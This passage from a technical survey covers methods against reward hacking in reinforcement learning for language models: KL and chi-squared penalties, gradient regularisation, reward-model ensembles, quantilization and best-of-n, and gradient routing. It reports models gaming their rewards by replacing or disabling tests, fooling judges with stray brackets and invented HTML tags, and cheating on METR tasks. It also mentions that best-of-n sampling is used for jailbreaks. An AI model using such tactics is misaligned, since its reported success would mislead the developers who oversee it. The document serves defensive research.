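Suppose that c is 10 and the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. When t is 1,000, 1% of the new policy's answers score above t, compared with one in a billion of the base policy's, and the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.15 nats. When t is a million, the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats, and the mean reward still rises by at least 10. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats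 at either threshold, because extreme answers would be so rare under the base policy that the logarithm of the probability ratio would grow as fast as t.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues find that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Tests of two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only wildly improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence to a policy and raise its mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed worse sequences.

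These findings do not explain Gao and colleagues' curves, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors are not independent, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make an answer worse. Errors in programming rewards clearly can depend on the true reward. The reward in Wong and colleagues' coding task cannot exceed 3.5, so it has no heavy tail, and a KL penalty cannot fail there in the way the theorem describes. But a program that replaces its own tests gets the full reward without solving the problem, so the error is largest where the true reward is lowest.

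### Regularising the states a policy visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing. It compares the actions that the trained and base policies would choose in the same state, but small differences in action can add up to a very different outcome over many steps. One of their tests simulates insulin treatment for diabetes, with a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

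They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with χ² divergence, which is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more common each state and action has become, minus one. KL takes the logarithm of that multiple and χ² does not, so χ² grows much faster when a policy does things that the base policy almost never did. In the heavy-tailed example with t at 1,000, KL is 0.15 and χ² is about 100,000. (Quantilization puts a fixed cap on the multiple.)

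Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to have some positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If the policy had to move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound on the true gain would be −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might have fallen. Training maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

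The three-action policy does not meet the condition, because every cheat scores more than every honest answer, but it does if honest attempts can fail. Suppose the base policy succeeds honestly 49.5% of the time for a reward of 1, fails 49.5% of the time for 0, and cheats 1% of the time for 1.5. The correlation is then about 0.96. The policy that maximises the penalised objective succeeds honestly about 95% of the time and cheats about 5% of the time, whereas without the penalty it would always cheat. Most of the improvement over the base policy comes from honest successes, but cheating is about five times as common. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because their definition requires a policy to end up with less true reward than the base policy.

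They tested the method in several simulations, training each version five times. The table gives the median true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin treatment (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No regularisation | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
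| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without regularisation, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. Both the KL and χ² penalties prevented this. The choice of penalty mattered most in the insulin task, where the KL penalty left the policy no better than its base, while the χ² penalty brought its performance close to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

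These figures somewhat overstate how well each method would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each, and finding that strength required the true reward. In real use, nobody knows r either. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy because there are no later states to visit. In this setting, χ² regularisation scored only slightly higher than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without regularisation scored 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

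### Constraining the update itself

A policy can also stay free to move away from its base, so long as it avoids the kind of change that tends to accompany gaming. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that gaming often exploits a sharp peak in the proxy reward. An oddly formatted wrong answer may score highly while nearly identical answers score badly. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a jump like this must be an error in the proxy. They therefore maximise

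mean reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters shift slightly. To apply the penalty, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one set of maths runs this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost hardly mattered.

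The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Either a rule or a language-model judge checked the maths answers. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on the instructions, and its true accuracy on the maths.

| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
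| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths with rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient norm rose around when the gaming began, so it could serve as a warning when no monitor is available.

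Ackermann and colleagues also found that a KL penalty works better if the developer periodically replaces the base policy with the current one. On a summarisation task, this raised a small Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute the gain to flatter solutions, since weakening the ordinary penalty did not match it.

The proof assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. It also does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. No such region appeared in the experiments, though disabling a test might be an example, because many different programs can do it and all of them pass.

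The benefit of gradient regularisation did not last in a small study by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.19 with no remedy. After two passes, it was zero in both cases.

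Their own remedy restricts the directions in which the parameters can move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the few directions in each weight matrix that this training changed most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. Like gradient routing, this method changes the gradient rather than the reward, but it treats every example the same way and doesn't confine any behaviour to a part of the network that can be deleted afterwards.

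With one, five or ten trusted directions, true reward after two passes through the data was between 0.51 and 0.53. The untreated model had peaked at 0.505 before it collapsed. With one direction, the model had not fully exploited the loophole after 400 steps, while the untreated model had done so within about 50. With five or ten, the model avoided the loophole for about 200 steps. Judging by the batch size, two passes take about 190 steps, so the reward figures for five and ten directions seem to come from just before the model began exploiting the loophole.

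The paper describes the work as preliminary. The method also needs a set of examples that somebody knows to be clean. That knowledge is a kind of label, although the developer doesn't have to recognise any gaming.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

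- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how much disagreement costs.

The table applies these rules to four invented answers, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
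| Fools one model | 2.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Unusual and excellent | 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Fools all three | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The mean still ranks the answer that exploits one reward model above the ordinary good one. The worst-case rule reverses that order, as does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.28. The worst-case rule also ranks the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because one reward model gives the excellent answer a low score. The answer that exploits every model ranks first under all three rules.

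Coste and colleagues used much the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. The gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but it did decline when taking the mean with noisy labels.

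Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of strength 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, and final performance suffered noticeably. An ensemble can therefore let the policy move further before the proxy becomes unreliable, which recovers some of the learning that a strong KL penalty would prevent. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five members.

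The five proxies in each ensemble shared a pretrained network and training data, and differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) examined how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Neither kind eliminated gaming, because sometimes every member made similar errors.

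A standard formula shows why adding members does not solve this. If each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.5, averaging three members cuts the error variance by a third and averaging five cuts it by 40%, but adding more members can never cut it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a gain in proxy reward carries over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the base model's answers. Averaging brings the two rewards closer only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

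Even a low correlation between reward models may be misleading. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work showing that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail together. Training will find these joint failures, because only errors shared by every model keep their full reward under any rule for combining the scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K using the judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with one evaluator. The model had apparently found strategies that all the evaluators rewarded. Wong and colleagues' coding models likewise fooled judges that were not used in their training.

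Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, and most recent designs try to reduce it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three small output layers and got about the same gold score as with three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants and describes a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were harder to game than ensembles of output layers. Members that share most of their parameters probably share more of their errors, so the designs that save the most compute may lose some of the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

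### Flaws that no label marks

An ensemble of reward models helps with an unnoticed flaw if only one of the models has it. An ensemble does nothing about a loophole in a test suite, because every copy of the suite passes the same bad program. The developer would need separately written tests, and even those could share gaps.

A KL penalty discourages useful learning as much as it discourages exploiting any flaw in the reward. Making an answer with a base probability of 2% into the usual one adds close to 4 nats of KL divergence, whether the answer is a cheat or the solution to a hard problem. On GSM8K, when the reward came from a judge that the model could fool, the KL penalty raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects have dropped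 the KL penalty for rule-based rewards for this reason, which leaves them exposed if the rule has a loophole.

For a penalty on moving away from the base policy to work as a defence, that policy also has to be reasonably honest. If it already games the task, as o3 did in every run of one of METR's tasks, the penalty would slow down any attempt to train the gaming out.

The developer still has to choose the penalty's strength, and the experiments all relied on information that the training reward did not provide. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward, and Ackermann and colleagues used separate evaluations to compare settings. A developer could use a modest number of answers that people have checked carefully, which is much less work than building a monitor that can judge every training example. If those people cannot recognise the gaming either, a weak penalty may let it through and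 a strong one may prevent useful learning without any benefit. The developer then cannot tell which has happened.

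## Quantilization: sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A KL penalty limits the average change in a policy, so a few answers can still become far more likely. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, a divergence of 0.15 nats was enough to make extreme answers ten million times as common. Quantilization instead limits how much more likely each answer can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

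### The quantilizer and its bound

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions that a base policy might take by their proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q. It measures this fraction by the actions' total probability under the base policy, and samples within it in proportion to each action's probability. With q at 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the base policy would do. With q at 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy could take.

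An action in the top fraction has probability π₀(a)/q, where π₀(a) is its probability under the base policy. Actions below the cut-off have probability zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is at most π₀(a)/q. So for every action, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

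expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the base policy / q

Setting the cost to 1 for gaming and 0 for everything else turns this into a limit on how often the quantilizer games. If the base policy games in 1 of 10,000 episodes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 games in at most 1 of 100. If the base policy games in 5 of 100 episodes and q = 0.05, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection.

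The bound holds for every cost function, so it covers a monitor's blind spots and cheats that nobody has thought of. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, it would break the bound for a cost that falls on that action alone. A quantilizer maximises the expected proxy reward under this cap by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

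Cheating often scores higher than honest work, so the worst case is realistic. The table applies quantilization to the previous section's base policy, the one whose honest attempts can fail. An honest success scores 1, a failure 0 and a cheat 1.5.

| q | Honest success | Honest failure | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
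| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer eliminates the failures and only doubles the cheating. Below that, there are no failures left to remove, so lowering q only replaces honest successes with cheats. A KL penalty does worse, with about 88% honest successes even at its best strength, because it raises the probability of cheats, which score 1.5, more than that of honest successes, which score 1. The quantilizer raises the probability of everything above the cut-off by the same factor.

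But the proxy reward is highest in the bottom row. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that stronger selection can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling obeys the same kind of bound, with n in place of 1/q. It can return an answer a only if a is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n × π₀(a).

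Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning answer a when no two answers have the same score:

F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

F(a) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If gaming always outscores honest work and the base policy games with probability ε, best-of-n therefore games with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 100, this is 0.995%, just under the limit of 1%. For ε = 5% and n = 20, it is 64%, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would always game. But best-of-n gains less proxy reward for the same guarantee. On average, the best of 20 answers ranks at about the 95th percentile of the base policy's answers, while a random choice from the top 5% ranks at the 97.5th.

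Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula in the previous section, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, and that the actual divergence can be much smaller. If the base policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is very unlikely and n is not too large.

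Adding a safety check does not necessarily prevent the worst case. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version of best-of-n that picks the highest-scoring answer among those that a learned safety check accepts. In one constructed case, a rare unsafe answer passes the check and has the highest score, so the method returns it whenever it is sampled. If the answer's base probability is 1 in 10,000, it has a 95% chance of appearing in about 30,000 samples. The check and the reward model can still both have a small average error, because they misjudge only an answer that almost never occurs. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n to jailbreak models, or get them to produce output that their safety training should prevent.

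A developer can build something closer to a quantilizer by sampling N answers and choosing at random among the best k. Answer a appears N × π₀(a) times among the samples on average, so the chance of returning it is at most N × π₀(a)/k. Returning the best of 100 answers can therefore make gaming up to 100 times as common, while choosing randomly among the best ten limits the increase to ten times. With the base policy that games once in 10,000 episodes, this lowers the limit on gaming from 1% of episodes to 0.1%.

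The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But sampling from a base policy is easy when that policy is a language model, and several recent methods make a similar compromise between following the base policy and maximising a score. Soft best-of-n chooses among n samples with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a low λ makes the choice nearly random and a high λ makes it close to ordinary best-of-n. Like ordinary best-of-n, it can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because it can return only what it has sampled.

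Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions the average true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. Their algorithm HedgeTune searches for the best n or λ, but it requires a set of answers whose true rewards are known. They also propose setting the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. This method has only one parameter to tune and comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

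*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses a randomised choice among samples to keep the reward model's training data private. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, then as n increases, the average error in the chosen answer's score grows without limit under best-of-n but levels off under the randomised rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but penalises atypical answers, which a reward model is more likely to score wrongly.

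All these methods generate several answers for each one they use. Developers can avoid this extra computation by training a model to imitate the selected answers, and Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n this way to fine-tune Llama 2. The bound then applies to the selected training examples, but not necessarily to what the model learns from them. If the developer samples from the new model and selects again, the factors multiply, so three rounds of best-of-10 can make gaming up to 1,000 times as common.

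### What the base policy has to provide

To choose q, a developer needs an upper limit on how often the base policy games. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no gaming, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then game at most 10% of the time. To have the same confidence that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 games at most 1% of the time, they would need about 30,000 clean answers. The bound holds whether or not the people checking can recognise gaming, but it is useful only if they can, because otherwise the developer doesn't know what rate to put into it.

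A base policy that imitates trustworthy people may also be less safe than those people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the result matters in practice. A quantilizer has a related weakness, because its bound is relative to the model, not to the people the model imitates. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something those people would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do it up to 10% of the time.

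The base policy must also be competent, because quantilizing does not separate rare good answers from rare cheats. Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem honestly 1% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time. With q at 0.011, about 91% of the quantilizer's answers are honest solutions. If the two rates are swapped, the honest share cannot exceed about 9% at any value of q. The same model can be a good base policy for some tasks and useless for others. If METR caught every case of gaming by o3 on HCAST, quantilizing with q = 0.1 would keep the gaming rate there below 7%, but on the RE-Bench task that o3 always gamed, there would be no honest attempts to sample.

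### When the proxy also undervalues good actions

The proof requires costs that are never negative. If the cost is the proxy reward minus the true reward, then an action's proxy reward must never be lower than its true reward. Let k be the average cost of the base policy's actions. Then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends this to proxies that can undervalue an action by up to c. The guarantee then falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 9c when q is 0.1. Under the base policy, benefits that the proxy misses may offset harms that it misses, but a quantilizer can make the harmful actions more common while dropping the beneficial ones. If there is no limit on how much the proxy can undervalue or overvalue an action, only imitating the base policy has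 any guarantee.

In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that such limits are unrealistic in general, because an AI system's actions could bring enormous benefits or harms. He finds quantilization most useful when some actions are fairly common in the base policy and much better than its average.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with human play as the base policy. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, while the true goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true goal was to stay up and move forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction of the human games.

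The quantilizers achieved more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three games. The more important comparison is with a network that imitated all the human games, since that needs no proxy reward. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than this network. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than it in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee. Small values of q also leave very little data to learn from. With q = 0.01, only about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper games remain.

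### Long tasks

The bound becomes much weaker when a quantilizer makes a separate choice at every step. Each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a particular sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. Suppose a coding agent makes ten edits, each time choosing between two equally likely options, and one combination of edits disables a test. The base policy produces that combination once in 1,024 attempts on average, but quantilizing every edit with q = 0.5 could produce it every time. The increase can be this large because the harm depends on the combination of edits. If the edits were independent and each did its own separate harm, the expected total would at most double.

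The alternative is to sample whole attempts and choose from the best half, which at most doubles the rate of any kind of gaming. But this improves performance much less than selecting at each step. Picking the better of two options at all ten steps amounts to finding one attempt in 1,024, and a quantilizer that selected whole attempts that strictly could also raise the rate of gaming by a factor of up to 1,024. For a chatbot, it makes sense to choose between complete answers instead of individual tokens, as best-of-n does. For an agent that acts in the world, someone has to predict how each attempt would turn out or run it in a sandbox, because carrying out a harmful attempt to score it does the harm.

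A developer could also cap the occupancy measure that Laidlaw and colleagues regularise, so that the policy takes each action in each state at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. This limits harm from a single state or action, however long the task. It would not guard against the ten edits unless the state included a record of earlier edits.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) avoids repeated choices by having an agent choose once where to stay. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. The threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of states with corrupted rewards, so it is 0.99 if 1 state in 10,000 is corrupt. The agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero as that share shrinks. The proof assumes that the agent can safely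 visit every state, which is unrealistic if a single visit can cause lasting damage.

An agent that runs for long enough might also modify itself or build other agents. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it does so. MIRI's summary gives a partial answer, which is that if the base policy almost never hands decisions over to an agent that maximises the proxy reward, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. But even a small risk per decision accumulates over many decisions. If the base policy would hand over control in one decision in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so in one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of this happening at least once could be as high as 63%.

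## Gradient routing: sending flagged examples to removable parameters

Quantilization limits how often a policy games the reward, but it needs a base policy that rarely does so. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn to game the reward and is designed to confine that learning to parameters that the developer deletes after training.

Researchers have implemented gradient routing in three main ways since 2024. The designs differ in what they mask, whether they start from an untrained network, and how they prepare the kept parameters to work without the removable ones. These choices affect how much gaming leaks into the kept parameters and how much useful learning is lost when the others are removed.

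### Changing the backward pass

Networks compute gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards. Every value the network computes can be treated as a node in a graph, with connections to the later values that depend on it. For a loss L and a node v,

∂L/∂v = sum over u of ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v

where u runs over the nodes that v feeds into directly. Each term is the effect that v has on the loss through one connection.

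Cloud and colleagues multiply each term by a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next. For example i, the routed derivative D is

Dᵢ(v) = sum over u of αᵢ(v, u) × Dᵢ(u) × ∂u/∂v

starting from Dᵢ(L) = 1. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection, a fraction weakens it, and a negative weight reverses it. The weights act only on the backward pass.

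In practice, nobody sets a weight for every connection. Cloud and colleagues put masks on the activations (the outputs) of a few layers, with one line of code per layer:

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × detach(activation)

In the PyTorch programming library, the function detach returns the same value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The two parts always add up to the original activation, but only the part without detach passes a gradient back, and the mask multiplies that gradient. With a mask of −0.75, for example, the output is −0.75 + 1.75 = 1 times the activation, while the gradient is −0.75 times its usual value.

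### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues used these masks to remove knowledge from language models, in a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. Their main test used a small transformer. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons.

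The model had 28 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The aim was to make it bad at predicting stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. **Expand.** The researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five blocks.
2. **Route.** They trained the whole model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the tree stories, they set the mask for the original parts of those blocks to −0.75 and let the new neurons learn normally.
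3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then repaired the damage by training briefly on 64 of the other stories. Two steps or fewer were usually enough.

The strength of the mask depended on the word. "Tree" got the full mask and "the" got almost none. "Bird", which is about four times as common in the tree stories as in the others, fell in between.

Besides confining learning, a negative mask trains the original neurons to predict tree stories worse while the new neurons learn to predict them better. Cloud and colleagues worried that this opposition, rather than localisation, might explain why the model did badly on tree stories after they deleted the new neurons. Their early checks suggested that it did not. Compared with a model never trained on tree stories, the routed model did worse on the words in those stories that they had not routed, but better on the routed words. They also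 added neurons to a model and deleted them without routing anything, which hardly changed the model's loss.

The method was hard to tune. In a forum post, Cloud and colleagues list choices a developer must make, including which words to route, how many neurons to add, and whether to use negative weights. Even after careful tuning, the model was noticeably worse at ordinary stories. Routing single words would also work poorly for gaming, since the same line of code can be legitimate in one program and a cheat in another. The two later designs instead route whole documents or whole attempts at a task.

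### Masking parameters instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Selective Gradient Masking. For a flagged example, the code runs ordinary backpropagation through the whole network, then sets the gradients of the kept parameters to zero before the update.

A very small network shows how this differs from masking activations. The network multiplies its input by a first weight, which belongs to the removable parameters of an earlier layer, and sends the result to two neurons, one kept and one removable. Each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the output is the sum of the two neurons' contributions. Suppose the input and all the weights are 1, so the output is 2. The example is flagged, the target is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The table shows how strongly training pushes each weight upwards.

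| Weight | No masking | Masking the kept neuron's activation | Masking the kept parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight (removable) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Into the kept neuron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of the kept neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Into the removable neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Out of the removable neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking the kept neuron's activation stops flagged examples from updating the weight into the neuron but not the weight out of it, because the gradient for the outgoing weight doesn't pass back through the neuron. A flagged example of cheating can therefore still change how the network uses the neuron. The mask also halves the gradient on the first weight, because half of that weight's effect on the output runs through the kept neuron. Masking the parameters instead avoids both problems.

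Shilov and colleagues apply the mask in every block of the transformer. Before training, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each block and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons, rather than adding new neurons. They also divide the training data into three groups.

| Data | Removable parameters in the forward pass | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | On | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | On | Kept and removable |
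| Trusted | Set to zero | Kept only |

Training on the trusted data teaches the kept parameters to work without the removable ones. This happens throughout training, whereas Cloud and colleagues' model was repaired only briefly at the end. In the main experiments, the trusted group was a random 10% or 25% of the data that the developers wanted the model to learn.

Unlabelled data updates both sets of parameters because nobody knows what it contains. If it updated only the kept parameters, they would learn everything from any bad example that the labels missed. Because the removable parameters are updated too, they may absorb some of what those examples teach, but they also learn some useful things, which the developer then deletes.

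Shilov and colleagues compared the designs by trying to remove knowledge of biology from models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. With activation masking, the model's final loss was roughly what a model trained on filtered data reached a fifth of the way through training. Selective Gradient Masking slowed learning much less, and the final model's general knowledge matched what ordinary training would have achieved with about 5% less computation. When the researchers left the weights leading out of the neurons and attention heads unmasked, the model learned other subjects better, but the trade-off between keeping those subjects and removing biology got worse.

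Strict masking also limits what the removable parameters can learn. Before the deletion, the model had learned only as much biology as ordinary training would teach with 15% of the computation. A version with more removable neurons and looser masks raised this to 70%, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge. This limit could matter when routing is used against gaming, even though the full model doesn't need to cheat well, because removable parameters that barely learn the flagged cheats may not learn much from the unflagged ones either.

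### Two adapters on a pretrained model

Both designs train a language model from scratch, but gaming often appears later, during reinforcement learning, and repeating the original training to deal with it would be very expensive. Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) for this situation. It is unrelated to GRIFT, the gradient-based monitor described earlier.

GRAFT freezes the pretrained model and adds two adapters, one kept and one removable. Each adapter is a small MLP that runs alongside the existing one in every block, so the MLP's output x → MLP(x) becomes

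MLP(x) + kept(x) + removable(x)

Each adapter's output weights start at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Ward and colleagues trained, the two adapters together had about 0.7% as many parameters as the model. Deleting the removable adapter drops the last term. Because the original model is frozen, it can't learn any gaming during this training, but any gaming it already does will remain after the deletion unless the kept adapter learns to suppress it.

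A more common kind of adapter, LoRA, changes an existing weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. When Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters, they separated the two kinds of behaviour less well. The likely reason is easiest to see if each adapter can make any change it likes to the same matrix W. The network then uses

W + Δ₁ + Δ₂

and the loss depends only on the sum. The gradient for Δ₁ is therefore always the same as the gradient for Δ₂, whatever the two have already learned. If flagged cheats have changed Δ₂ a great deal, an unflagged cheat still updates both equally. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this effect to build up during training.

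Separate MLP adapters have their own neurons. The gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is proportional to how active that neuron is. Suppose training on flagged cheats has made a removable neuron respond to cheating, so that its activity on an unflagged cheat is 0.9, while a kept neuron's is 0.1. The weight out of the removable neuron then gets an update nine times as large. Separate adapters could divide up learning by content in this way, though the example doesn't show how often they do. Ward and colleagues did not publish figures for the comparison with LoRA.

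### One training step in GRAFT

GRAFT modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group average.

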